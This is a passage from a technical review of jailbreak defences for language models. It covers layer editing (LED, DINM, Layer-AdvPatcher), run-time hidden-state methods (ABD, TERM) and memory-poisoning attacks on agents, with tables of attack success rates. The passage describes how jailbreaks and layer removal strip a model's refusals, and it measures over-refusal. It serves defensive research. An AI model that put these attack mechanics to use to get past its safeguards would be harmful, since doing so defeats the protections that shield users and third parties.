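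Without an attack, 13.5% of the final answers were harmful and 26% of the plans were unsafe. TRACE raised the rate of unsafe plans to 91.5% but left the rate of harmful answers about the same, so a tester who read only the final answers would have missed the attack's effect.

None of the defences made much difference to these earlier steps. Self-Reminder cut harmful answers under MINJA from nine to three, but the agent still retrieved the planted material every time. Self-Eval stopped every harmful answer in all three tests but left the plans and memory largely unchanged. It also raised the time per task under TRACE from 122 to 503 seconds.

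An unsafe plan does no harm until the agent acts on it, and the tests ran without real-world effects. The measurements of tool use are also hard to interpret, since 94% of the agent's search queries were unsafe even without an attack, presumably because the tasks themselves were harmful. The results for planning and memory are clearer, because both changed sharply when the attacks began.

A safety prompt may also fail to reach the component that makes the decision. In this framework, Qwen3.5-4B normally chooses the tools even when Llama writes the answer, so an instruction given only to Llama comes too late to affect that choice. IA would also have difficulty with MINJA, because IA analyses the user's current message, which may be entirely harmless when the harmful material comes from the agent's memory.

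## Layer-specific Editing: changing early layers to restore refusals

Layer-specific Editing (LED) builds the defence into a model's weights, so it covers every request without lengthening the input or requiring a second reply, whereas a safety prompt protects a model only where a developer inserts it. Zhao and colleagues released LED in May 2024 and published it that November in the Findings of EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing.

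Removing certain early layers, called safety layers, from a chat model made it answer plain harmful requests that it normally refused. When the complete model was given a jailbreak, reading the hidden states near the end of the network as words showed that several layers, called toxic layers, favoured the harmful answer. Layer-specific editing (LED) changes the weights of the safety layers and a few middle layers so that the toxic layers favour a refusal.

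### Finding the safety layers

Because the hidden state is a running sum, a researcher can remove a layer by passing the hidden state on unchanged, and the model still produces text. For a model $f$ with $L$ layers, the version without layers $l$ to $l+n$ is

$$f_{l,n} = P(f, l, n), \qquad 1 \le l \le L, \quad 0 \le n \le \min(L/2,\; L-l).$$

Zhao and colleagues always keep layer 0 because it is important to the rest of the network. They remove at most about half the layers, since the output stops making sense beyond that.

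They then put harmful requests to each shortened model. Whenever the reply is harmful, every layer in the missing run gets one point. If $c_l$ is layer $l$'s total over all requests, the safety layers are the $k$ layers with the most points:

$$S = \operatorname{arg\,Top}k_{\,l}\; c_l.$$

In one example, Llama2-7B explained how to steal petrol from a car when either layers 3 to 5 or layers 7 to 11 were removed, so this request gives one point to each of those eight layers. A small change in which layers are removed can change the result. The same model told a racist joke on request when layers 3 to 5 were removed, but when layer 6 was also removed it produced only a muddled sentence, which counts as a failure.

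The team writes that the search stops removing layers once a reply is harmful, but its algorithm tries every permitted run of layers, which comes to 408 runs per request on a 32-layer model.

The team applied the analysis to 100 requests from AdvBench and four models: Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. Removing safety layers made all four much more likely to answer plain harmful requests. The points clustered in the early layers, and the late layers got almost none. The counting method doesn't explain this pattern, because points awarded at random would peak in the middle. If the team tried every run, layer 16 of a 32-layer model would belong to about 150 of them and layer 4 to only about 60.

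The role of the safety layers is less clear. Early layers also help a model interpret its input, as Zhao and colleagues note, so a model without them may fail to refuse because it can no longer interpret the request. GPT-4, which judged the replies, was not always reliable. It counted one reply about money laundering as a successful answer to a request about hiding a corpse.

Vicuna and Mistral often answer plain harmful requests even with no layers removed, so the team gave them a safety message to make them refuse. The layers identified in these two models may therefore be the ones needed to follow a written safety instruction, rather than those that hold any caution learned in training.

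### Finding the toxic layers

The second step uses the logit lens. Let $v_l$ be its scores for all words at layer $l$ when the input is a jailbreak, and let $t_{\text{toxic}}$ be the harmful token that the model actually goes on to produce. The toxic score is

$$T(h_l) = \frac{v_l(t_{\text{toxic}})}{\max(v_l)}.$$

Suppose a layer gives "Sorry" a score of 0.6 and "Sure" a score of 0.4, and the model's reply begins with "Sure". The layer's toxic score is $0.4/0.6 \approx 0.67$, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the layer counts as toxic even though its highest-scoring word is a refusal. The last layer's toxic score is always 1 if the model picks its most likely token. Zhao and colleagues average the toxic scores over 500 jailbreak prompts.

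Their algorithm uses a different score. It starts with a set $R$ of refusal tokens, collected from the model's replies to plain harmful requests, and computes

$$\text{score}(h_l) = \frac{\max_{r \in R} v_l(r)}{\max(v_l)}.$$

Here a layer qualifies if its score is below 0.5. In the example above, the score is $0.6/0.6 = 1$, so the layer does not qualify. The two rules give different results for the paper's example. If "Sorry" and "Sure" are the only candidates, the text's rule selects a layer when "Sure" has more than a third of the probability, while the algorithm's rule requires more than two thirds.

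The mismatch seems to come from a revision. In the preprint, Zhao and colleagues used the refusal score throughout and called the selected layers "target layers". The published text uses the new toxic score, but the algorithm still uses the refusal score. The experiments probably used the refusal score, because the preprint contains the same results.

For Llama2-7B, the preprint also reports a refusal score of 1 in all the late layers with plain harmful requests. With jailbreaks, the score was between 0.4 and 0.6 in layers 26 to 30 and below 0.2 in layer 31, the last one. Refusals thus remained strong candidates until the final layer, and some of the layers were close to the threshold for selection. The team chose layers 29, 30 and 31 for both models they tested LED on.

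In another measurement, the effect of a jailbreak also appeared late in the network. The team took 50 GCG and AutoDAN prompts and changed as few tokens as possible to produce two variants of each, a harmful request that the model refused and a harmless request. The hidden states of all three versions were similar up to about layer 10. From layer 11, the harmless version differed clearly from the other two, which remained similar through the middle layers and separated only in the late ones.

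This agrees with the finding that hidden states can encode a request as harmful even when a jailbreak suppresses the refusal. It also suggests that a defence needn't teach the model from scratch to recognise the harm in a jailbreak.

### Changing the weights

For the last step, LED needs pairs of a plain harmful request $X_{\text{harm}}$ and a safe reply $Y_{\text{safe}}$. For each toxic layer $t$, the loss is

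$$L_{\text{edit}} = -\log P_f(Y_{\text{safe}} \mid X_{\text{harm}}, h_t).$$

This is small when the hidden state $h_t$, read as words, gives the safe reply a high probability. Ordinary fine-tuning computes such a loss only at the end of the network. LED computes it at several layers and uses each result to find an update $\Delta_t^l$ for every layer $l$ in the set of edited layers:

$$W^l \leftarrow W^l + \Delta_t^l.$$

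LED does not change the weights of the toxic layers. Zhao and colleagues argue that removing all the harmful knowledge from them is impractical, because nobody can list every prompt that might elicit it and earlier editing methods failed to erase such knowledge completely. Other methods do edit the toxic layers, including Layer-AdvPatcher, from *Layer-Level Self-Exposure and Patch* (2025).

On Mistral-7B, the team edited safety layers 2 to 6 and middle layers 13 to 15. On Llama2-7B, they edited safety layers 4 to 6 and the same middle layers. They added the middle layers to involve more of the network in refusing, but they give no rule for choosing them. The algorithm samples extra layers from the whole model.

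The training pairs came from 200 harmful requests in the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, a competition on attacking language models. None of these requests resembled the AdvBench requests used for testing. The pairs contained no jailbreaks, so any protection against jailbreaks had to generalise from plain requests. On Llama2-7B, the late layers already ranked a refusal first for plain harmful requests, and training could only strengthen that preference.

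Zhao and colleagues write in their conclusion that LED "does not require any adversarial samples", but this is true only of the weight updates. They used 500 jailbreak prompts to choose the toxic layers, and they don't say which attacks produced the prompts. If the prompts came from the attacks in the main test, then LED was developed using some information about that test.

### Results on two models from 2023

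The main experiment compared LED with several other defences, most of which work differently from those in the earlier comparisons:

- Self-Reminder was a long safety message in the model's conversation template, another variation on the prompt of that name.
- The perplexity filter rejects prompts that a small language model, GPT-2, finds very improbable.
- Paraphrasing has GPT-4 rewrite the prompt first.
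- Self-Examination asks the model whether its own reply is harmful and replaces the reply with a refusal if the answer is yes.
- SafeDecoding raises the probability of refusal wording while the model writes.
- LoRA fine-tuned all layers on the same 200 requests as LED.

ASR on Mistral-7B, in per cent, was as follows. The preprint and the published version have the same figures.

| Attack | None | Self-Reminder | Perplexity filter | Paraphrasing | Self-Examination | SafeDecoding | LoRA | LED |
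|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 64.8 | 3.3 | 64.8 | 61.7 | 1.5 | 0 | 32.1 | 0 |
| GCG | 100 | 84.8 | 0 | 58.5 | 11.5 | 14.6 | 34.2 | 10.9 |
| PAIR | 85.0 | 53.8 | 85.0 | 70.5 | 9.4 | 18.6 | 34.6 | 8.1 |
| AutoDAN | 100 | 77.8 | 100 | 56.4 | 8.7 | 12.5 | 58.8 | 11.2 |
| GPTFuzzer | 100 | 71.2 | 100 | 74.2 | 29.2 | 15.0 | 39.6 | 13.4 |
| DeepInception | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60.3 | 18.5 | 71.0 | 13.1 |

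LED lowered the success rates of all five jailbreaks from 85–100% to 8.1–13.4%. Its average of 11.3% was the lowest in the comparison, against 15.8% for SafeDecoding and 47.6% for LoRA. Self-Examination did better against AutoDAN, and the perplexity filter stopped every GCG prompt, but both did poorly against some other attacks.

Mistral-7B had so little safety training that it answered almost two thirds of the harmful requests without any jailbreak. Some of LED's gain on this model therefore comes from teaching it to refuse at all. Llama2-7B is a better test of the claim that LED strengthens existing refusals:

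| Attack | None | Self-Examination | SafeDecoding | LoRA | LED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GCG | 43.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 12.8 | 0 |
| PAIR | 2.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AutoDAN | 26.5 | 0 | 0 | 18.5 | 0 |
| GPTFuzzer | 23.5 | 12.9 | 5.6 | 8.8 | 0.9 |
| DeepInception | 8.7 | 8.3 | 0.4 | 5.2 | 0.9 |

With LED, no attack succeeded more than 0.9% of the time. SafeDecoding did nearly as well, with a clear difference only on GPTFuzzer.

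Zhao and colleagues do not name the judge used for these two tables, so readers cannot tell how it would treat a reply that warns the user and then complies. They do say that GPT-4 judged the replies in the experiments on removing layers.

When used as the examiner in Self-Examination, the edited Mistral-7B detected harmful replies better than the original model did for every attack. It did worst on DeepInception, whose long stories with several characters make the harmful content hard to pick out. For that attack, having the edited model answer the prompt directly worked better than using it as the examiner.

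On general questions, LED cost less than the other defences for which the team reported scores:

| Model | Defence | MT-Bench | Just-Eval average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 7.26 | 3.44 |
| Mistral-7B | Paraphrasing | 6.71 | 3.12 |
| Mistral-7B | SafeDecoding | 6.89 | 3.22 |
| Mistral-7B | LED | 7.08 | 3.28 |
| Llama2-7B | None | 6.55 | 3.17 |
| Llama2-7B | Paraphrasing | 5.81 | 2.93 |
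| Llama2-7B | SafeDecoding | 5.99 | 2.95 |
| Llama2-7B | LED | 6.48 | 3.17 |

Zhao and colleagues call the loss negligible, at 2% for Mistral-7B and 1% for Llama2-7B on MT-Bench. But Mistral-7B's average score on Just-Eval fell by about 5%, and its score for depth fell by 11%, from 2.65 to 2.36.

### Which layers matter

To test the choice of layers, the team edited different sets of them in Mistral-7B and repeated four of the attacks. Each column is one set of edited layers, and the attack rows give ASR in per cent.

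| Test | None | 4 | 13 | 26 | 2–9 | 2–6 and 13–15 | 2–6 and 26–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 85.0 | 12.3 | 19.0 | 78.4 | 5.0 | 8.1 | 13.4 |
| AutoDAN | 100 | 17.7 | 24.8 | 78.8 | 6.5 | 11.2 | 24.6 |
| GPTFuzzer | 100 | 13.3 | 15.0 | 93.6 | 9.4 | 13.4 | 26.7 |
| DeepInception | 100 | 39.9 | 43.0 | 96.2 | 13.4 | 13.1 | 32.7 |
| MT-Bench score | 7.26 | 6.94 | 7.13 | 7.04 | 6.64 | 7.08 | 6.78 |

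The strength of the defence depends on which layer is edited. Editing layer 4 alone cut PAIR's success rate from 85% to 12.3%, while editing layer 26 alone left it at 78.4%. Editing a single early layer gave most of the full method's protection, except against DeepInception.

Layer 13 is harder to explain in terms of safety layers. The team chose it as a layer that contributes little to refusals, yet editing it alone worked almost as well as editing layer 4, with a smaller loss on MT-Bench. Removing layers shows which ones the model currently needs in order to refuse, but other layers may also be good places to strengthen refusals. Perhaps an edit only has to come early enough for later layers to build on it. There are 15 layers between layer 13 and the first toxic layer, compared with only two for layer 26.

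Editing late layers as well as early ones seems to weaken the defence. Editing layers 2 to 6 and 26 to 28 protected the model less well than editing layer 4 alone against three of the four attacks. One possible reason is that training can easily lower the loss by changing the late layers. Small changes just before the toxic layers may be enough to make the model refuse the plain training requests, so training changes the early layers less. Those late changes may not generalise to jailbreaks. Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

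Editing layers 2 to 9 gave the best protection overall but lowered the MT-Bench score from 7.26 to 6.64. The team prefers a mix of early and middle layers because it lowered the score only to 7.08. Smaller differences on MT-Bench mean little, though, because editing layer 4 alone gave a lower score than editing it together with seven other layers, which is hard to explain except as noise.

The comparison omits layers 2 to 6 by themselves, so it can't show what the middle layers add. It also omits a random selection of early and middle layers, which would test whether the search for safety layers is worth the effort. The team evaluated the candidate sets with the same attacks as in the main results. If they picked the mix because it did well here, the main results somewhat overstate how well the defence works.

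### Whether the training target matters

LED differs from ordinary fine-tuning in which layers it changes and where it applies the loss. To separate the effects of these two differences, Zhao and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune only the safety layers of Mistral-7B on a small dataset. This gave little protection against any attack except GPTFuzzer. They suggest that LED's advantage comes from aligning several late layers with the safe reply, whereas LoRA trains only the final output.

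The result suggests that choosing the right layers is not enough. But the two methods also differ in how they update the model, since LoRA restricts the update to small added matrices and LED changes the weights directly. The paper does not include a fair test of the training target, which would run LED twice on the same layers, once with the loss at layers 29 to 31 and once with the loss at layer 31 only.

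The LoRA baseline may also have had too little training. Even with LoRA in all layers, Mistral-7B answered 32.1% of plain harmful requests, a poor result for a model just trained on refusals. When the team gave LoRA on the safety layers a larger dataset, its protection improved considerably, although LED remained ahead. More data can therefore close part of the small-data gap that might otherwise be credited to LED's design.

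LED took 6.2 hours on one A100 graphics processor, longer than any of the LoRA variants. LoRA took 1.5 hours when applied to all layers and 3.4 hours when applied to the safety layers with the larger dataset. The search for safety layers may take up much of LED's time. With 200 requests and 408 possible runs each, an exhaustive search would require more than 80,000 replies. A developer needs to spend this time only once per model.

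### A second team's results

Wang, Weng and colleagues (2025) later used LED as a baseline for their own editing methods in *DELMAN*. They found no official implementation, so they rebuilt LED from the description in the original paper. They trained it on 200 HarmBench requests paired with refusals written by GPT-4, and used HarmBench's classifier as the judge. For Llama2-7B, they edited the same layers as Zhao and colleagues. For Vicuna-7B, on which Zhao and colleagues had never tested LED, they chose layers 9 to 11 and 13 to 15.

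They ran GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR on requests from four public collections. Average ASR in per cent was:

| Model | None | LoRA | SafeDecoding | LED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 82.1 | 23.2 | 10.7 | 8.8 |
| Llama2-7B | 23.2 | 8.6 | 1.2 | 2.6 |

This largely confirms the original safety results, with a named judge and different training data. LED again did much better than LoRA and about as well as SafeDecoding.

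Wang, Weng and colleagues conclude that LED generalises poorly to requests from collections it was not trained on, but their evidence is weak. On Vicuna-7B, GCG succeeded 34% of the time on requests from JailbreakBench, but only 3% to 6% of the time on the other three collections, two of which were also new to LED. AutoDAN and PAIR did about equally well on requests from new collections and from those used in training. The 34% shows a real weakness, but it is one of twelve results for that model.

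*EVA* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, extended the comparison to three more models. Its results for helpfulness are much worse than those in the original study. The table shows MT-Bench scores from both teams.

| Model | Tested by | Without LED | With LED | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Zhao and colleagues | 7.26 | 7.08 | −2% |
| Llama2-7B | Zhao and colleagues | 6.55 | 6.48 | −1% |
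| Vicuna-7B | DELMAN team | 6.77 | 3.70 | −45% |
| Llama2-7B | DELMAN team | 6.89 | 5.80 | −16% |
| Mistral-7B | EVA team | 7.93 | 7.09 | −11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | EVA team | 7.79 | 7.29 | −6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | EVA team | 8.82 | 7.87 | −11% |

On Llama2-7B, Zhao and colleagues reported a loss of 1%, while a second team that edited the same layers found a loss of 16%. The second team was promoting a rival method and had to guess at settings such as the learning rate, so its version may be harsher than the original. But a developer working from the original paper would have to make the same guesses. The 1% loss probably depends on careful tuning.

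Editing lowered Vicuna-7B's scores far less on narrower tasks than on MT-Bench. Its accuracy fell from 77.7% to 76.0% on yes-or-no questions about a passage, and from 86.2% to 83.1% on judging the sentiment of a sentence. Wang, Weng and colleagues point out that MT-Bench, unlike these tasks, consists of multi-turn conversations. The edited model may have lost some of its ability to write long answers, or it may have started refusing harmless questions, but the published scores don't show which.

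### Over-refusal and attacks on the edited model

Zhao and colleagues suspected over-refusal in one case, attributing the low MT-Bench score after editing layers 2 to 9 to a model that had become "overly sensitive" to harmless requests resembling harmful ones. But they did not test for over-refusal, either on that version or on the one they recommend. MT-Bench and Just-Eval can't replace XSTest, because neither specialises in harmless requests that look harmful. Such a test is particularly important for LED because it trains only on harmful requests and refusals, with no harmless requests in the loss to discourage over-refusal.

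The team acknowledges that the harmful knowledge also stays in the model. LED makes the model less likely to express it, but they leave open where it is stored and how to erase it.

The ASR figures have an equally important gap. Zhao and colleagues generated their jailbreaks from AdvBench requests, but they do not say whether they ran each attack on the edited model or reused prompts prepared on the original. This matters most for GCG, which tunes its suffix to one set of weights, so any change to the weights might make an old suffix fail. The LoRA results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation, because GCG still succeeded 34.2% of the time on Mistral-7B after fine-tuning had changed the model throughout. But they don't show how well LED would work against a suffix optimised on the edited model.

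The later studies do not resolve this question. Wang, Qiu and colleagues regenerated GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR prompts against models edited with their own method, but not against models edited with LED.

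## Other ways of changing selected layers

LED changes early and middle layers so that the late, toxic layers are more likely to produce a refusal. Two other editing methods, DINM and Layer-AdvPatcher, instead change the layers that their designers believe produce the harmful answer. Activation Boundary Defense and TERM leave the weights unchanged and alter hidden states while the model runs.

### DINM: one edit from one example

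DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring) appeared two months before LED. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, start from a single jailbreak prompt with one safe and one unsafe reply. They run both replies through the model and select the layer at which the hidden states are furthest apart:

$$\ell_{\text{toxic}} = \arg\max_{\ell}\; \lVert h_\ell^{\text{safe}} - h_\ell^{\text{unsafe}} \rVert_2.$$

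They also call this the toxic layer, but LED defines the term by the words read from a hidden state. Hidden states usually have larger norms in later layers, so an unscaled distance probably favours those layers.

DINM then trains one matrix in that layer's MLP for a few steps to make the safe reply more likely. A second loss term keeps the model's answer to an unrelated question the same. DINM also ends every query with a short instruction to answer correctly if the request is reasonable.

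The team tested DINM on its own benchmark, SafeEdit, which combines 540 harmful questions with 48 attack templates and uses a trained classifier as the judge. The table gives the ASR in per cent for prompts whose question and template both differed from those in the training example.

| Model | No defence | Instruction only | Edit only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 78.9 | 44.7 | 47.8 | 22.5 |
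| Mistral-7B | 51.3 | 25.2 | 39.4 | 6.4 |

The instruction alone did better than the edit alone on both models, so much of DINM's protection comes from a safety prompt. The choice of layer still matters. Editing a random layer of Mistral-7B instead reduced the average share of safe replies across all tests from 96.6% to 67.9%, below the 71.6% with the instruction alone.

The edited models sometimes refused ordinary questions. When asked which city hosts the International Criminal Court, they usually apologised and said they had no opinions. They also tended to repeat themselves, and Mistral-7B's accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell from 51.2% to 47.5%. Wang and colleagues present DINM as an attempt to erase toxic content from the weights, but their measure of toxicity in the edited region fell by only 2.72%.

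### Layer-AdvPatcher: unlearning the model's own harmful answers

Layer-AdvPatcher, the method in *Layer-Level Self-Exposure and Patch*, targets layers that favour words of agreement. The team gave the model 100 harmful requests and used the logit lens to read the hidden state at each layer. For every layer $l$, they added up the probabilities of ten words or word stems, such as "sure", "glad" and "certain":

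$$S(l) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{t \in T} P_l(t \mid X_j).$$

Here $T$ is the list of words and $X_j$ is one of the $N$ requests. The score jumped at layer 28 in Mistral-7B and across layers 21 to 24 in Llama2-7B. But the team edited layers 29 and 30 in Mistral-7B and layers 30 and 31 in Llama2-7B. Counting layers from 1 instead of 0 could explain a difference of one layer in Mistral-7B, but not the larger gap in Llama2-7B.

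Before the edit comes a step called self-exposure. The team fine-tunes the highest-scoring layer to produce harmful answers, then gives this altered copy of the model harmful requests with about a tenth of the tokens missing. The copy's varied answers become examples of what the original model should unlearn. The loss for the edit is

$$L = \sum \log P(Y_{\text{harm}} \mid X_{\text{harm}}) + \lambda L_{\text{rand}} + \beta L_{\text{reg}}.$$

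Minimising the first term makes the collected answers less likely. $L_{\text{rand}}$ trains the model to answer harmful requests with random harmless text, and $L_{\text{reg}}$ keeps its behaviour on harmless data close to the original. In Mistral-7B, the edit changes only some of the attention weights and a normalisation step in the two layers.

#### The case for and against editing late layers

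Zhao and colleagues rejected edits of this kind for LED because nobody can list every prompt that might draw out harmful knowledge. Self-exposure partly meets this objection by producing more varied examples than a fixed dataset contains. However, the examples come from known requests with words missing, so they include few new ways of disguising a request.

The Layer-AdvPatcher team also argues that changing the layers most responsible for harmful answers should preserve the model's general knowledge, while changing other layers could damage it. They add that safety prompts do not remove the harmful content from the weights.

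Their results support the claim about general knowledge better than the claim about safety. The table shows ASR in per cent and the average harmfulness of the replies, which a language model rated from 1 to 5. HEx-PHI, like AdvBench, is a set of plain harmful requests.

| Test | ASR, Mistral-7B | Harmfulness, Mistral-7B | ASR, Llama2-7B | Harmfulness, Llama2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 5.77 → 7.69 | 3.14 → 2.43 | 0 → 0 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
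| HEx-PHI | 17.24 → 23.79 | 3.00 → 2.59 | 0.69 → 1.38 | 1.18 → 1.17 |
| GCG | 41.35 → 58.65 | 3.88 → 3.22 | 14.42 → 13.46 | 2.00 → 1.82 |
| PAIR | 62.50 → 75.00 | 4.42 → 3.65 | 38.64 → 34.09 | 1.95 → 1.75 |
| DeepInception | 100 → 98 | 4.22 → 4.26 | 62 → 70 | 3.10 → 3.26 |

On Mistral-7B, the ASR rose in four of the five tests while the harmfulness score fell in four. The paper does not explain how attacks were judged successful. Success can't require the top harmfulness score, because DeepInception has an ASR of 100% but an average score of 4.22.

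The figures would make sense if ASR was measured by searching for refusal phrases. The edit trains the model to produce random harmless text instead of refusals, which such a search would count as a successful attack. If so, the edited Mistral-7B is somewhat safer than its ASR suggests, although its harmfulness score is still high, at above 3 for all three jailbreaks. The edit made little difference on Llama2-7B, whereas SafeDecoding cut the ASR of PAIR to 6.82% and that of DeepInception to zero in the same comparison.

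The models lost almost no ability. Average Just-Eval scores went from 4.54 to 4.53 for Mistral-7B and from 4.44 to 4.51 for Llama2-7B. The team did not test for over-refusal.

These results fit LED's ablation, in which editing layer 26 of Mistral-7B gave little protection. They don't show that every edit to a late layer will fail, because the two methods also differ in the weights they change and the outputs they train the model to produce.

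### Activation Boundary Defense: limiting extreme values

Defences can also target hidden states directly. Circuit breakers train a model to disrupt the hidden states behind harmful answers. JBShield (examined in *Revisiting JBShield*, 2026), Activation Boundary Defense (ABD) and TERM work on hidden states at run time.

In *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) compared the last token's hidden state at every layer of Vicuna-7B across 32,507 prompts, including 3,951 jailbreaks from seven attacks. Harmful requests without a jailbreak clustered in one region, whose edge they call the safety boundary. Jailbreaks mostly fell outside that region, with the largest shift in the low and middle layers.

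ABD tries to bring hidden states back inside this boundary. For each number $x$ in a hidden state at a selected layer $l$, it computes

$$x' = \alpha_l \tanh\big(\beta_l (x - \mu_l)\big) + \mu_l,$$

where $\mu_l$ is the average value at that layer, taken from 400 harmful requests. The function tanh levels off at −1 and 1, so $x'$ always stays within $\alpha_l$ of the average. With $\alpha_l = \beta_l = 1$, a value 0.1 above the average barely moves, while a value 3 above it ends up only 0.995 above.

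Gao and colleagues intend the penalty to affect only outliers. Close to the average, $x' - \mu_l \approx \alpha_l \beta_l (x - \mu_l)$, so ordinary values stay the same only if $\alpha_l \beta_l$ is close to 1. Their search for good settings started at $\alpha_l = 1$ and $\beta_l = 0.5$, which halves even small deviations.

The search uses Bayesian optimisation, which tries a combination of layers and settings, then uses the results to choose the next combination. It maximises

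$$J = w D + (1-w)\left(1 - \frac{n}{L}\right),$$

where $D$ is the share of attacks blocked, $n$ is the number of layers with a penalty and $L$ is the total number of layers. With $w = 0.8$ and 32 layers, adding a layer is worthwhile only if it blocks about 0.8 percentage points more attacks.

The selected layers included 5 and 12 in Vicuna-7B and 2 and 12 in Llama2-7B. The team takes this as confirmation that low and middle layers matter most, but the evidence is weak because the search began with layers 2 and 12 switched on.

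The main test used 50 AdvBench requests and a search for refusal phrases, and included IA. ASR in per cent was:

| Attack | Vicuna-7B, no defence | Vicuna-7B, ABD | Vicuna-7B, IA | Llama2-7B, no defence | Llama2-7B, ABD | Llama2-7B, IA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 96 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| AutoDAN | 94 | 56 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| PAIR | 70 | 24 | 0 | 28 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepInception | 90 | 42 | 0 | 26 | 0 | 0 |

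According to the abstract, ABD blocks over 98% of attacks on average. That is about right for Llama2-7B, but on Vicuna-7B ABD blocked only 69.5% of attempts using these four attacks. In a larger test on Vicuna-7B, AutoDAN succeeded 79% of the time despite ABD. The team suggests that models with little safety training have unclear boundaries, which would make suitable penalties harder to find.

IA's perfect record may be partly due to the judge, since replies under IA often contain refusal phrases. IA did badly on the smallest model, Qwen1.5-0.5B, where AutoDAN succeeded 98% of the time with IA and 64% with ABD. A model of that size may be unable to carry out the analysis that IA requires.

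ABD's main advantage is that it has little effect on response quality or speed. On Vicuna-7B, the average Just-Eval score was 3.28 without a defence, 3.33 with ABD and 2.69 with IA. A query took 2.3 seconds with ABD, the same as without a defence, and 4.3 seconds with IA. Like the evaluation of Layer-AdvPatcher, the evaluation of ABD did not include an over-refusal benchmark.

### TERM: reversing a layer's contribution

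In *TERM* (Target-free Entropy-guided Residual Modulation), Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed that different kinds of jailbreak occupy different parts of hidden-state space. Their method monitors how the model's attention changes as it writes, and has no fixed refusal direction or safe region.

At one layer, TERM measures how widely each token spreads its attention. If $p_1, \dots, p_K$ are the attention weights on the $K$ most recent tokens, the normalised entropy is

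$$H = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i.$$

It is 0 when all the attention goes to one token and 1 when every token receives the same amount. TERM averages $H$ over the attention heads and the latest few tokens to get $H_t$. It then subtracts the same average for the end of the prompt, $H_{\text{base}}$, and a small margin $\delta$:

$$\Delta H_t = H_t - H_{\text{base}} - \delta.$$

TERM divides $\Delta H_t$ by its typical recent size and converts the result to a signal $\eta_t$ between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 when attention has become clearly more diffuse. A running average of this signal sets a multiplier $\omega_t$ for the layer's own contribution to the hidden state:

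$$C_t = \rho C_{t-1} + (1-\rho)\eta_t, \qquad \omega_t = \max(-1,\, 1 - \beta C_t), \qquad h_{\text{out}} = h_{\text{in}} + \omega_t R_t.$$

$R_t$ is what the layer would normally add, and $\omega_t$ is the multiplier applied to it. When $\omega_t = 1$, the layer works as usual. At 0 it adds nothing, and at −1 it subtracts what it would have added. TERM applies the multiplier only to the most recent tokens.

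With the team's settings, $\rho = 0.5$ and $\beta = 9$, the rule acts almost like a switch. One strong signal raises $C_t$ from 0 to 0.5, which would make the multiplier −3.5, but the rule limits it to −1. If the signal then disappears, $C_t$ halves with each new token, and the multiplier becomes positive again after three tokens.

The reversal is essential. When the team did not let the multiplier go below zero, the average ASR on Llama-3.1-8B was 58.3%, little better than without a defence. It is less clear why reversing a layer should lead to a refusal. In a post hoc analysis, TERM moved the hidden states of GCG prompts towards the refusal direction and those of XSTest prompts away from it.

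The main tests used seven attacks, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives percentages without and with TERM for average ASR, over-refusal on XSTest and OKTest (a similar benchmark), and accuracy on school mathematics.

| Model | ASR | Over-refusal | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9 → 3.0 | 5.6 → 1.4 | 86.9 → 84.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.6 → 1.6 | 5.0 → 0.6 | 91.1 → 87.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.7 → 10.7 | 13.7 → 6.8 | 88.3 → 88.2 |

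Few defences reduce both harmful answers and over-refusal. TERM reduced both while keeping 94% of the undefended model's speed on Llama-3.1-8B, but these reductions were smaller on several newer models. On Qwen3-8B, the attack success rate fell only from 33.3% to 31.6%. On Qwen3-14B, it fell from 27.3% to 20.9%, while over-refusal rose from 2.9% to 7.4%.

The average for Qwen3-14B also combines changes in both directions. Of all the attack prompts, TERM blocked 15.9% that would otherwise have succeeded, but another 8.6% succeeded only with TERM. Dang and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work.

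They also tested intervening at different layers of Llama-3.1-8B while measuring attention at the 12th of its 32 layers. Intervening at layer 12, 16, 24 or 32 blocked 98% to 99% of attacks in a two-attack test. Over-refusal on XSTest was 1.2% at layer 12, 11.2% at layer 16, 7.6% at layer 24 and 98.8% at layer 32. The judge counted any answer without substance as over-refusal, so reversing the last layer may have produced nonsense instead of refusals.

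### Which layers carry refusal

LED's removal test pointed to early layers, while the word readings in both LED and Layer-AdvPatcher pointed to late ones. Studies from 2026 that intervene in other ways mostly point to the layers in between.

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training. They used two pairs of models and counted refusals of plain harmful requests. In the first pair, copying all the MLP weights restored 17 to 27 refusals out of 30, depending on the set of requests, while copying all the attention weights restored only 2 to 10. The MLP weights also mattered more in the second pair.

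They then copied the MLP weights in blocks of four layers, each time adding the block that increased refusals most. Layers 8 to 11 were chosen first in all six searches. In five searches, copying further blocks sometimes reduced refusals, so the effects were not additive. The result for attention may help explain why Layer-AdvPatcher, which changes mainly attention weights, did worse than DINM, which changes an MLP.

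*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) finds a similar location by intervening on hidden states. Across 40 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, the interventions triggered refusals most often in intermediate layers, at the tokens just after the harmful word. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the words of the request mostly determine the refusal signal in early layers, while the tokens that follow the request have more influence in middle layers.

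These methods measure different things:

| Method | What it measures | Layers |
|---|---|---|
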